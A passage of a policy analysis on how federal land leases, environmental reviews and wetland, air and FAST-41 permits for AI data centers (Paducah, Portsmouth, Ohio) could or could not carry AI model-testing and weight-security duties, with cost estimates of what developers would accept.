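The case for safety obligations on military land is weaker, though the law would probably allow them. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon threatens national defense wherever it runs, and the Secretary can also act in the public interest. But the Army is mainly interested in AI as a customer. It will want to know whether a model works in its own systems, and a model that does could still help a terrorist.

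An AI company might also distrust a military landlord that wanted to examine its models. Biden's order combined safety evaluations with government access to models for national-security uses. A company willing to have its models tested for dangerous abilities might still refuse to provide them for use in weapons. The Army could reduce this worry by having CAISI do the testing and by promising in the lease that the results would not give the Army any right to use the model.

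Congress could press for such terms, and it can amend section 2667. Some members are already scrutinizing the leases, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Towns have less influence; WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition, but local leaders may be powerless* (2026) found that local leaders have few ways to stop a project on a base.

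The Army could act sooner. It can change its November offer until bids close on January 18, 2027, and it amended its first request six times, according to the original posting (U.S. Army, 2025). It could require every AI company on the land, including those on an ordinary commercial campus, to have an approved plan for protecting its model weights. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the new leases will run for 25 years, so the Army could also revise the requirement at renewal, a generation earlier than at Fort Bliss. The requirement might leave the Army with no bids, which is what the Air Force got at Arnold. But many companies seem interested in the Army's land. An earlier Army call for ideas, on data centers and other subjects, drew 200 proposals, according to *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026).

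## How permits were sped up and whether they can carry AI conditions

A company that builds on its own land doesn't sign a federal lease, but it may still need a federal permit to fill a wetland there. If that permit could include a duty to test AI models or protect their weights, the government could impose that duty at campuses it doesn't own, including most of the one in Ohio. The law probably doesn't allow such a condition. Since July 2025, federal agencies have also been making these permits faster to get or removing the need for them.

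### What Trump ordered in July 2025

Executive Order 14318, which also repealed Biden's lease conditions, directs most of its benefits to "Qualifying Projects". Under the text in the Federal Register, a data center, or a project that supplies one, can qualify in any of four ways:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand
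- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it

Trump's order defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so every facility that fits the definition qualifies by size alone. *Watt's Next?*, a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, omits the 100-megawatt route from its list of ways to qualify, which makes the order look more selective than it is. The $500 million test matters mainly for suppliers, because a 100-megawatt data center would cost about $4.4 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. They include makers of chips and networking equipment, and builders of transmission lines and of gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, but not builders of wind or solar farms.

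To qualify, a developer therefore doesn't need to show that its project protects national security or say anything about the AI models it will house. The table lists what Trump told agencies to do for qualifying projects.

| Section | Subject | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Money | Commerce to offer support such as loans, grants and tax incentives | None |
| 5(a), 5(b) | NEPA exclusions | Agencies to list the ones they have and create new ones | 10 days for the list |
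| 5(c) | NEPA and federal aid | Presume that aid below half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a review | Immediate |
| 6 | FAST-41 | Publish permit timetables and move eligible projects to full coverage | 30 days after an agency names a project |
| 7(a) | Air, water, toxic substances | EPA to change its rules to speed up permits, on federal and private land | None |
| 7(b) | Contaminated land | EPA to identify sites and write guidance on reusing them | 180 days for the guidance |
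| 8(a) | Endangered species | One consultation to cover ten years of common construction work | After Interior and DOE identify sites |
| 8(b) | Wetlands and rivers | The Army to review whether data centers need their own nationwide permit | 180 days |
| 9 | Federal land | DOE, Interior and Defense to offer sites | None |

The order does not let agencies ignore the statutes that govern the permits, and no company can sue to enforce it. It also affects only part of what a developer needs. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Trump did nothing about water supply, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* explains that states and local governments typically decide where a data center can go.

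### Shorter environmental reviews

NEPA has three levels of review. An environmental impact statement is the most detailed. An environmental assessment is a shorter document that usually explains why the full statement is unnecessary. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that an agency has found normally do little environmental harm, so an official can often complete the review with a form. In 2023, Congress gave agencies one year to complete an assessment and two years to complete a statement, and limited the length of both.

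DOE began loosening its own procedures three weeks before Trump signed the order. Its July 2025 rule, in the Federal Register (2025), cites the 2023 law and a May 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which required judges to defer to agencies on the details of a NEPA review. DOE now publishes its procedures on its website as guidance so it can revise them quickly, and it has done so several times. In February 2026 it added an exclusion for building and running advanced nuclear reactors, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (February 2026)* (2026). That could help a developer in Idaho, where DOE favored bids that included new reactors.

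The current version, the Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026), lets a developer write its own project's environmental assessment or pay a contractor to do so. DOE must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. DOE also borrowed exclusions from other agencies in June and July. One, from the Agriculture Department, covers up to three miles of power line at 230 kilovolts or more, but not lines that connect major new power plants to the grid. This exclusion would suit a campus near an existing high-voltage line better than a campus like Paducah, which will bring gigawatts of its own generation.

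Another exclusion comes from the Coast Guard and covers new construction on previously disturbed land. In the Department of Energy's *Notice of Adoption of a United States Coast Guard Categorical Exclusion* (2026), DOE gives battery factories and mineral processing plants as examples and says it would use the exclusion for projects beside power plants and other industrial facilities, but it doesn't mention data centers. An old enrichment plant is disturbed land, but the project must also match the scale of nearby buildings, follow local zoning and not bring many more vehicles. A gigawatt campus with thousands of construction workers might not meet the vehicle condition. The Coast Guard marks this exclusion as more likely than most to involve unusual circumstances that call for a fuller review.

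DOE has used an older exclusion for its leases. In May 2026 it decided that it could lease 785 acres at Paducah without a detailed review, according to its *CX-270971* (2026). Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 18 No. 42* reports that DOE had tentatively set aside 785 acres for its data center solicitation. DOE's form for the decision, *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel B)* (2026), relies on an exclusion for property transfers. DOE handled another 188 acres at Paducah the same way, according to its *CX-270955* (2026).

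On the form for the 785 acres, DOE also ticked a box stating that it had not split up a larger project to avoid review. An opponent could dispute that, because DOE had been advertising the site for data centers for months. DOE could answer that a lease disturbs no soil and that a later review can cover the buildings. It did study construction elsewhere at Paducah, where the uranium company General Matter plans a plant. DOE's full environmental assessment, *DOE/EA-2327* (2026), covers preparing that site and licensing, building and operating the plant.

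The environmental group CATF (2025) warned that DOE's changes would reduce public involvement and that the resulting backlash could cause delays. It also argued that DOE had no right to exempt from NEPA either emergency orders to power plants or permits for cross-border power lines. DOE kept both exemptions in the July 2026 version.

Congress exempted loans and other aid from NEPA when the agency doesn't exercise "sufficient control and responsibility" over how the recipient uses the money or over its effects. Trump's presumption turns that test into a percentage of the project's cost, which is hard to apply. In Ohio, the $33.3 billion for the gas plants is less than a tenth of what a 10-gigawatt campus would cost by Epoch AI's estimate, but it could be most of the cost of the plants alone. Whether the presumption applies depends on what an official counts as part of the project and on whether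 money from Japan counts as federal aid. A court would in any case apply Congress's control test, so a small grant with strict terms might need a review even if a larger one with no terms didn't.

### Faster water permits, and projects that need none

Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, a developer needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill a wetland or stream that federal law protects. The Corps reviews large projects one at a time and issues an individual permit for each. For work that does little harm, it issues nationwide permits, which approve a category of activity in advance. The developer usually notifies the local Corps office and in most cases can begin work if it gets no reply within 45 days.

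The Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2024 the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a notice, compared with 253 days for a standard individual permit. Those figures predate Trump's order, so they don't measure its effect. The projects also differed, since those that got individual permits were mostly ones that would do more damage.

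The Army Corps of Engineers reissued its nationwide permits on January 8, 2026, eleven days before Trump's deadline for reviewing them. After a few commenters asked it to, the Corps added data centers, including AI facilities, to the examples in an existing permit for commercial developments. It did not create a separate permit for them. A project can use the existing permit only if it destroys no more than half an acre of protected streams and wetlands, a limit the Corps left unchanged.

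*Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*, from the environmental organization NRDC, calls the result a new shortcut for data centers. Data centers could already get streamlined water permits before the Corps changed the wording, however. An analysis of Corps records from January 2024 to June 2026 found at least 26 data centers with such permits (Willson, 2026, *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*). One of them, an Amazon-backed project near Canton, Ohio, got its permit in August 2025, months before the change. Lobbyists for AI data centers have asked the Corps to expand these permits (Willson, 2026, *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits*).

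A 2023 Supreme Court decision, *Sackett v. EPA*, has probably helped developers more than the Corps's new wording, because it removed many wetlands and streams from federal protection. Willson found dozens of data centers going up without a federal wetlands permit. One is in Milam County, Texas, where OpenAI rents a campus from SB Energy. The developers had applied for a permit but withdrew the application after EPA told its staff in 2025 to read the decision even more narrowly. *How 5 Indiana data centers avoided needing federal water permits* (Gerber, 2026) describes the same thing at five sites in Indiana.

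### Air, wildlife and contaminated land

A data center with its own gas turbines or a large bank of diesel generators may need an air permit before construction. In May 2026, EPA (2026) proposed letting developers pour some foundations and install wiring and pipes before they have that permit, provided those parts emit nothing. Developers could start building sooner, but the permit review would take as long as before.

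The main objection is that once a company has spent heavily on a site, the agency is under pressure to approve it. Environmental and health groups responded to the plan in NRDC's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026). EPA also told its regional offices that they needn't take the full 45 days allowed for reviewing a state's operating permit. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* notes that this can save only so much time, because opponents still have 60 days to petition against the permit, and Congress set that period to begin when the 45 days end, even if EPA finishes early.

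Data centers have also faced lawsuits over air permits. Greenberg Traurig's *Data Centers and Air Quality* describes continuing litigation over turbines and says air permits are increasingly central to data center development. A developer that supplies its own power to avoid waiting for the grid therefore takes on a different legal risk.

Trump wanted one wildlife consultation to cover routine construction at many sites for ten years. Agencies then wouldn't have to ask the same questions about tree clearing at every campus, though a developer may still have to deal with a particular species on its land. Seven of the sixteen sites DOE first advertised are on the Superfund list of contaminated land, according to Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center*. DOE holds that NEPA doesn't apply to Superfund cleanup because the cleanup law already requires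 a similar study. So DOE can clear an old plant without a NEPA review, but that doesn't settle what review a new data center needs there.

### The Ohio campus as a test of speed

SB Energy's private land beside the Portsmouth plant includes streams and wetlands that the Corps still regulates. *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits* (Salley, 2026) reported in October that the project would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands. The company expected to need an individual permit and applied to the Corps on May 27, 2026. It also needed state approval, and its state application (SB Energy, 2026) attached two Corps documents on which waters federal law covers after *Sackett*.

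The US Fish and Wildlife Service is also involved. SB Energy told the Permitting Council that consultation was under way over the northern long-eared bat and other bats that might live on the site, and that the Corps's review would require a biological assessment of the effects on them.

The same filing included a request for help under FAST-41, a 2015 law that requires agencies to agree on and publish a permitting timetable for a large project. The law doesn't change the legal standard for any permit. Once a project is covered, an agency that wants more time must ask the Permitting Council's executive director. In April 2026, a data center near Richmond, Virginia, became the first to enter the program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026). The Ohio campus followed on June 11, fifteen days after SB Energy's Corps application.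 The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes the campus as the first project in the program's high-performance computing category.

SB Energy relied on the ordinary tests in the 2015 law, not on Qualifying Project status. It said its project needed a NEPA review, would cost more than $200 million and couldn't use a shortened process. The NEPA test creates a tension in Trump's order, because a developer that avoids review through an exclusion loses the usual route into FAST-41, although the council can consider other routes.

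On September 28 the council's director extended the timetable to give the Corps more time for its environmental assessment and permit decision. SB Energy had changed the project area to avoid a cultural site, according to Forster (2026), in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*. The company's latest state filings cover less than 500 acres, down from more than 1,000. SB Energy told Forster it dropped the land for several reasons, including to keep the rest of the development in one piece.

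The Permitting Dashboard now gives January 29, 2027, as the completion date, with two of the four reviews finished. If the Corps meets that date, it will have taken 247 days from the application, six fewer than its average for an individual permit in 2024. The campus is far bigger than an average project, and SB Energy caused at least part of the delay, so the Corps may still have worked unusually fast. But Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* reported the Permitting Council director's claim that running the timetables for a data center and its power supply in parallel saves 25 percent of the time, and the result so far doesn't support that. A July copy of the Corps's project page, the Permitting Dashboard's *FAST-41 Postings by Agencies for PORTS Technology Campus*, listed no lawsuits.

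SB Energy is starting work before the Corps decides on its permit. It told Forster in November that it was beginning to grade a limited area where the work wouldn't disturb any waterways, and that it expected to start building the first 800 megawatts before the end of the year. It also said that the campus would consist of "multiple standalone projects" and that the permit application didn't include all of them. A condition in the Corps permit might therefore not apply to some of OpenAI's buildings.

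### Why a duty to test AI models would probably fail

Suppose the Corps's district engineer for southern Ohio approved SB Energy's permit on the condition that CAISI test every new model before anyone ran it on the campus. The Corps often adds conditions to permits, but requiring model tests would not fit the purpose of those conditions.

The Army Corps of Engineers says its engineers add conditions to nationwide permits to minimize a project's environmental effects, such as restricting work to certain times of year or making a developer restore wetlands elsewhere to replace the ones it destroys. For individual permits, the Corps's general regulation on special conditions, 33 CFR 325.4, requires a condition to be directly related to the impacts of the proposal, appropriate to their scope and degree, and reasonably enforceable.

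The testing duty fails the first part. SB Energy proposes to the Corps that it put soil and concrete into streams and wetlands. If it moved the building 300 yards onto dry ground, OpenAI could run the same model with the same dangers, and the Corps would have no say. Filling the wetland adds nothing to the model's dangers. A security duty fails for the same reason, since the theft of model weights does not harm streams or wetlands.

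The duty might pass the third part. A Corps district office has nobody who can evaluate an AI model, but it could ask for a dated letter from CAISI, much as it relies on wildlife specialists for questions about bats. SB Energy's lawyers would have a stronger argument if they attacked the missing connection rather than the Corps's lack of expertise.

Recent Supreme Court decisions on NEPA also suggest that courts would resist AI conditions in permits. DOE's procedures cite an earlier case for the rule that an agency isn't responsible for an effect merely because it wouldn't have happened without the agency's approval. These cases concern what an agency must study and don't directly settle what it may require. Still, a judge who thinks the Corps needn't study what happens inside a data center is unlikely to let it regulate the AI models there.

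Other permits have similar limits. An air permit can restrict how many hours a turbine runs, and the bat consultation can lead to rules on when SB Energy cuts down trees. A state can add conditions to a federal water permit when it certifies that the project meets its water standards, but those conditions have to concern water quality. If the campus had a nuclear reactor, the reactor's federal license would require guards and fences, which would protect the reactor and perhaps the computers next door, but it wouldn't require anyone to test an AI model.

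In Ohio, a permit would also bind the wrong company, because SB Energy would be the permittee and OpenAI its tenant. The Army Corps of Engineers' standard form, as used in its *Department of the Army Permit* for a Texas desalination plant, applies to the permittee "or any future transferee". In Effingham County, Georgia, OpenAI itself needs permission to alter 72 acres of wetlands for a data center (Landers, 2026, *OpenAI data center would fill 72 acres of wetlands*). If OpenAI holds that permit, a condition would bind it directly, though the legal objection would be just as strong.

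### The argument from the public interest

Before it issues an individual permit, the Corps weighs the project's benefits against its harms to decide whether it is contrary to the public interest. The factors listed in its regulations, 33 CFR 320.4, are broad and include economics, energy needs, safety and, in general, the needs and welfare of the people. Even with a nationwide permit, an engineer can require an individual review if "any other factor of the public interest" calls for one.

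This could support a respectable argument for AI conditions. The Permitting Council says the Ohio campus could strengthen national defense and American leadership in AI. If the Corps counts those benefits when it decides that the campus is worth the loss of some wetlands, it should arguably also count the chance that a model trained there helps someone build a weapon. Requiring a test would then reduce one of the harms the Corps weighs.

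The argument supports weighing AI risks more strongly than it supports imposing a test. The Corps can consider a wide range of factors when it decides whether to grant a permit, but its rule on special conditions requires a direct link to the proposal's impacts. In practice, "safety" has meant things like whether a dam will hold. The Supreme Court has also said that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides questions of vast economic and political significance. Regulating the most advanced AI models through wetland permits would be easy to challenge under that doctrine.

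The Corps may already be stretching its review for other purposes. Trade groups for wind and solar companies complain that Corps guidance is blocking their permits, according to Heatmap. In a sworn declaration, they said the French developer ENGIE had to spend millions of dollars redesigning a wind and solar farm in Missouri because the guidance effectively ruled out a permit. If that account is right, an agency can change a project by making a permit hard to get, whether or not a judge would eventually approve. A developer with a billion-dollar building waiting might likewise accept an AI test to get its permit.

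That would be a poor basis for a safety rule, because the duty would last only until a company found it worthwhile to sue. The companies whose models most needed testing would probably sue first.

A voluntary condition would have a stronger legal basis, because the regulation on special conditions also lets an engineer add one at the applicant's request without meeting the usual test. SB Energy could ask the Corps to write OpenAI's testing promise into the permit, though it has no obvious reason to do so. That would give the government a formal way to enforce the promise.

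### Tying the optional benefits to AI commitments

No company has a right to every benefit in Trump's order, so an official might try to reserve them for developers that accept AI duties. For example, a Secretary could designate a project as a Qualifying Project only if its AI company agreed to protect model weights to Security Level 3 and give new models to CAISI. This would avoid the problem with permits, because a developer that refused could still apply for them in the ordinary way.

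Under the current order, the offer would interest hardly anyone, because any AI data center above 100 megawatts already qualifies without a Secretary's help. For the offer to matter, Trump or a later president would first have to issue a new order under which projects no longer qualify by size or spending. The developer would also need its tenant's agreement, because the order's "Project Sponsor" is whoever leads the financing, which in Ohio is the developer, SB Energy.

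Even then, the status might matter little, because most of the important benefits come from statutes, and an agency can't easily withhold them from a company that meets the statutory test.

| Benefit | Who gets it now | Room for an AI condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide water permit | Any project below the half-acre limit | Almost none |
| Categorical exclusion | Any action with little environmental effect | Very little |
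| FAST-41 coverage by the usual route | Projects over $200 million that need a full NEPA review | Little |
| FAST-41 coverage by other routes | Projects the council chooses to include | Some |
| Loans, grants and other money | Whoever the agency picks | A good deal, if the law behind the money allows it |
| Federal land | Whoever the landlord picks | A good deal |

The ratings are judgments. The low ones are low because Congress or an agency has already decided who should get the benefit, on grounds unrelated to AI. A data center that would destroy a quarter of an acre of wetland does the same harm whether or not CAISI has tested its models. An engineer who put it through a 253-day review for refusing the test would have trouble justifying that in court. SB Energy got its FAST-41 coverage by meeting the usual criteria, so it isn't clear that losing Qualifying Project status would have hurt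 it.

Financial support is the most promising item on the list for attaching AI conditions. The Commerce Department chooses whom to support under section 3 of the order, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the money. The main legal limit is the statute that provides the funding, because a program Congress created to build power plants might not allow conditions on testing AI models.

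Attaching AI conditions to federal aid could also expose the aid to a challenge under NEPA, which doesn't apply when the agency doesn't control how the recipient uses the aid. If Commerce insisted on approving every model that ran in a subsidized building, an opponent could argue that Commerce had taken control of the project and should have done an environmental review first. Commerce could reply that it controls only the software, and that testing a model doesn't change how much water and electricity it uses. That reply seems right, but a developer trying to close a loan might not want to test it in court. Commerce could reduce the risk by asking for promises that don't involve its approval, such as a promise to report thefts of model weights.

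### Permits that no longer exist

When an agency removes a permit requirement, it also removes a chance to attach AI conditions. In Milam County, the developers withdrew their wetlands application and confirmed that they needed no permit, so the Corps had no decision to make. If Congress amended the Clean Water Act to allow AI conditions, they would not apply to that campus or to the dozens of other data centers without a wetlands permit. A company building on wet ground in Georgia could face conditions that its competitors in dry parts of Texas would not.

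The public also loses a chance to comment. A nurse practitioner near Canton told Willson that by the time she heard about the Amazon-backed data center, construction equipment was already on the site. The Corps had issued the only federal permit the project needed without asking for comments. An individual permit comes with a public notice, which a resident or researcher could use to ask who would train models in the building and how they would protect those models. The Corps might not be able to act on the answers, but the answers would be on record before construction.

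There is still a good case for faster permits. Making a data center wait eight months over a wetland does a lot of harm to a developer with a worthwhile project and does nothing for someone who wants AI models tested. If permits can't lawfully carry AI duties, it makes little sense to keep them slow in the hope that they might. Faster permits do hurt AI policy indirectly, through the leases. Trump told EPA to speed up permits on private land as well as federal land, and a developer that can build quickly on private land has less reason to accept the terms of a DOE lease.

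At least on DOE's own land, a shorter environmental review doesn't limit the department's power to set lease terms, because NEPA doesn't dictate what a lease contains. DOE plans to lease the 785 acres at Paducah under the Hall Amendment, the same law it used at Portsmouth. Using a categorical exclusion to shorten the review doesn't stop DOE from adding an AI security or safety obligation before Brookfield signs.

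## How much a developer would accept in exchange for land and speed

Brookfield would accept such a duty only if Paducah, with the duty attached, were still worth more to it than its next-best site. An inequality describes the choice. A developer signs if

> V × T + S > C + V × D

V is the value of having the campus running for one more month. T is the number of months the federal site saves compared with the developer's next-best site, and S is everything else it saves, such as taxes. C is the cost of complying with the duty, and D is the number of months by which the duty delays the opening. Dividing by V gives a more useful form:

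> T > D + (C − S) / V

Each month of delay that an obligation causes cancels a month of the time saved, whatever a month is worth to the developer. The obligation's cost in money matters less as each month becomes more valuable.

### What a month is worth

Estimates of V for a 1-gigawatt campus differ by a factor of about 25, depending on who gains from the earlier opening.

Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning and running a typical gigawatt campus at $8.5 billion, including the cost of the computers spread over their lives. The figure rises to about $13 billion if the computers last only three years. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimate that renting a gigawatt costs an AI company around $12 billion a year at a conservative price. A large block of computing available within months can fetch up to $50 billion because it is so scarce. They also calculate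 that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year by using one gigawatt to sell access to its models.

| Who gains from an earlier opening | Yearly gain per gigawatt | V, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Owner charging an ordinary rent | $12 billion rent − $8.5 billion cost = $3.5 billion | $0.29 billion |
| Owner charging the top rent | $50 billion − $8.5 billion = $41.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
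| AI company selling access to its models | $100 billion − $12 billion rent = $88 billion | $7.3 billion |

The last row is generous because it leaves out the cost of training the models and assumes that customers would buy all the campus's output. The top rent has some support from a reported contract. Willison (2026) quotes a company filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at SpaceX's Colossus sites. That would be $50 billion per gigawatt-year if it bought 300 megawatts, the size of the first Colossus, or $15 billion if it bought a full gigawatt, which is still above the ordinary rent.

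Most of the income from a lost month is gone for good, because the computers in a data center and the AI models lose value quickly. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a developer can now match a 2023 model for less than $10 million, although the original cost tens of millions to train. The buildings last for decades, so an earlier opening does move some income forward instead of adding to it. The ordinary rent is the safest starting point for a negotiator. Scaling the Carnegie Endowment's estimate for a late opening up to a gigawatt gives a similar figure, $0.4 billion a month.

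### How many months would pay for strict security

Suppose DOE required a building with shielded rooms, controlled entrances and vetted staff. A 10 percent premium on everything except the computing hardware would add $1.4 billion to construction costs. Five hundred extra guards, screeners and testers at $200,000 each would cost $100 million a year, or $1 billion over ten years. Together, these assumed costs make C $2.4 billion. The table shows how many months a federal site would have to save to cover that amount, ignoring any other savings.

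| Who does the calculation | If the duty causes no delay | If it causes six months' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Owner charging an ordinary rent | 8 months | 14 months |
| Owner charging the top rent | 0.7 months | 6.7 months |
| AI company selling access to its models | 0.3 months | 6.3 months |

When computing is scarce, delay accounts for nearly all of what a security requirement costs the developer, and walls and guards cost almost nothing by comparison. An official who wants strict security should therefore focus more on settling the requirements before the architect starts work than on making them cheap to meet.

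Delay is most expensive after the computers arrive, because the owner is paying for them whether or not they run. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about power use and prices, a gigawatt campus uses roughly $590 million of electricity a year. Switching it off therefore saves only about $50 million a month, while the owner loses $1 billion a month in ordinary rent. If DOE took 45 days to approve a customer's security plan while the finished building stood idle, the wait would cost about $1.4 billion, as much as the secure construction. The same 45-day review would cost nothing if DOE did it during construction.

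A duty that permanently restricts how people use the computers is harder to offset with land and speed. If limits on network connections and software cut the campus's rent by 10 percent for ten years, the owner would lose $12 billion, or 41 months of profit at the ordinary rent. The 10 percent is invented, but people who want strong security often share the concern behind it. AI Lab Watch expects SL5 to be very costly, mainly because it would slow development, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap* expects that security strong enough to stop a state would slow research a lot. No federal site seems likely to save a developer three and a half years, so DOE could probably get SL5 for one building on a campus but not for all of it.

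A safety duty might require an AI company to give CAISI 30 days with a new model before running it on the campus. The company could keep earning money from older models during the wait, so it would lose only the extra revenue from the new one. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, each wait would cost roughly $0.8 billion per gigawatt. A company that already spends a month testing a model before using it could run both sets of tests at once and lose very little.

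The developer and the AI company would also have to divide these costs. The developer pays for the walls, while the AI company gains most from an early opening. In Ohio, OpenAI will start paying rent only as SB Energy completes capacity, so SB Energy would be the first to lose money from a delay. But a developer could recover $2.4 billion over ten years by raising an ordinary rent by 2 percent. A tenant expecting to earn eight times its rent is unlikely to abandon the deal because of that increase.

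### Whether federal land is faster

The calculation depends on T, and the planned dates suggest that T is sometimes negative. The private dates in this table are outside estimates, and the other dates come from DOE and OpenAI.

| Campus | Land | Size | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | DOE | 1.8 gigawatts | Complete in 2031 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | DOE and private | 8 gigawatts for OpenAI | First 800 megawatts in 2028; construction until 2032 |
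| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | Private | 2.3 gigawatts | Complete by mid-2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Private | Several gigawatts | First phase in January 2028 |
| SpaceX "MiniHard" | Private | 450–500 megawatts | About five months after the structure started going up in March 2026 |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest private sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Brookfield will need more than four years from DOE's announcement to finish its campus at DOE's Paducah site. If Brookfield could have built the same campus on private land in two years, it should have refused DOE's site even if the site came with no AI duties.

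Brookfield presumably couldn't have built as quickly at its next-best site, which may have had a longer wait for a grid connection or no prospect of 1.8 gigawatts at all. Epoch AI's two-year figure covers only private campuses that developers managed to build, and it excludes the time they spent finding power beforehand. A campus can also start operating long before it is complete, and Paducah's date may depend on its new gas plants. Still, DOE can't count on a developer valuing its land for speed.

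Portsmouth looks faster, with its first 800 megawatts due about two years after the groundbreaking. OpenAI says that phase will mostly use the existing infrastructure of AEP, the local utility. That part of Ohio has such good transmission lines because of the old enrichment plant, but SB Energy can connect to them from the neighboring farmland as well as from DOE land.

The county's map suggests how SB Energy is using that freedom. WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) reports that only two of the 17 planned data centers are on DOE property, and that one of the two is smaller than the others. DOE may not have had enough cleaned land for more. Even so, building near an old enrichment plant could save considerable time while signing DOE's lease saves almost none, and DOE can demand terms only in exchange for the time its lease saves.

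### Zoning, cleanup and the risk of a new president

Federal land offers some protection from local bans, which are becoming more common. In Athens County, about an hour from Piketon, residents crowded two public meetings on July 28 after a company showed interest in building a data center. The township, city and county had all declared moratoriums by August 4, according to the Athens Independent.

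If a developer thinks a private site has a one-in-four chance of a one-year moratorium, avoiding that risk saves three months on average, which is worth about $0.9 billion per gigawatt at the ordinary rent. That would cover over a third of the cost of the assumed security duty. AI companies seem to value federal land mainly as protection against such delays. Anthropic asked the government to give developers the option of building on federal land "when doing so aids permitting", and it wanted private land to remain available too. Federal land offers only partial protection, because a town can still object to a new gas pipeline outside the site, and state regulators can still reject the power contract.

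Other savings are small or may be negative. DOE normally charges market rent, and land is a minor part of a campus's cost. In Ohio, SB Energy has promised to pay for faster cleanup of the old plant, an expense that a private seller of farmland would not ask it to cover. DOE land's property tax exemption is worth little if the county also exempts the private buildings.

A federal lease also exposes a developer to changes of administration. Latitude Media reports that since March 2026 the Interior Department has paid offshore wind developers roughly $2.7 billion to give up nine federal lease areas, and that seven states have sued to stop the payments. It argues that a later president who disliked data centers could do the same to them, and that their leases are more exposed than the wind leases because no statute sets what DOE would owe for taking a site back.

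The comparison is a little strained, because the wind companies agreed to leave and were paid for it, and a president would find it much harder to reclaim a working campus than an empty patch of sea. Lenders may still charge more for the risk. If they added one percentage point to the interest on the $14 billion that a gigawatt campus costs without its computers, the developer would pay about $140 million more a year, which is more than the assumed cost of the guards and testers. DOE could lower that cost by writing a compensation formula into the lease, and a developer might accept an AI duty in return.

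### What developers have already agreed to

Developers have made substantial commitments when officials asked for them. The broadest example is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on March 4, 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*.

The companies that signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) agreed to supply their own power, pay for grid upgrades, and keep paying for new capacity even if they don't use it. They also agreed to make their backup generators available to the grid during shortages where possible. Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* points out that the pledge is nonbinding, so utilities and regulators will have to turn it into enforceable rates.

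At Portsmouth, DOE turned the national pledge into promises for one project. According to the department, SB Energy agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and substations, accept a separate electricity rate for data centers, and either cut its power use or supply the local grid in emergencies. SB Energy had not signed the pledge, so the government could evidently get a pledge from the large AI companies and later apply its terms to a site developer.

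The local payments are smaller, and most of them are still only proposals.

| Payment at Portsmouth | Amount | Payer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines and substations | $4.2 billion | SB Energy | Promised |
| Faster cleanup | Undisclosed | SB Energy | Promised with the lease |
| Community benefits agreement | $40 million | SB Energy | Promised |
| Community grant fund | $40 million | OpenAI | Promised |
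| Credits for OpenAI's coding tool for Ohio students | Up to $84 million | OpenAI | Promised for 2026–27 |
| Payments in place of property tax | $1.5 billion | SB Energy | Proposed |
| Upfront payments to local governments and a foundation | $300 million | SB Energy | Proposed |
| Guaranteed minimum in place of local sales tax | $1.5–2.25 billion | SB Energy | Proposed; conditions unsettled |

The proposals come from the term sheet that Pike County published on November 18. Each building would be exempt from tax on its land and structure for 15 years. In place of property tax, SB Energy would pay $120 million by September 2029 and about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. These payments would total $1.5 billion only if SB Energy built all 17 buildings.

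It is debatable how much of this is a concession by SB Energy. By Epoch AI's figures, a 470-megawatt building would cost about $6.6 billion without its computers, so a yearly payment of $5.4 million is less than 0.1 percent of that. A property tax might not cover some of the equipment included in that cost, but the county is probably giving up a lot of revenue too. The $300 million also depends on a new port authority exempting construction materials from sales tax.

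*Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that the commissioners first saw the full term sheet at the meeting where they approved it. The county's lawyer told them that no money would arrive until they signed a definitive agreement. Six days later, about 100 people packed a public meeting on the terms. WKKJ's summary of SB Energy's other proposed commitments covers jobs, quality of life, the environment, electricity, and services such as roads and water, but does not mention AI models.

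These payments total about $8 billion, excluding the cleanup, or $0.8 billion per gigawatt for a 10-gigawatt campus. That is a third of what the strict security duty might cost. The precedent therefore supports asking SB Energy for cheaper AI duties, such as reporting thefts of model weights, more than it supports asking for shielded rooms across the whole campus.

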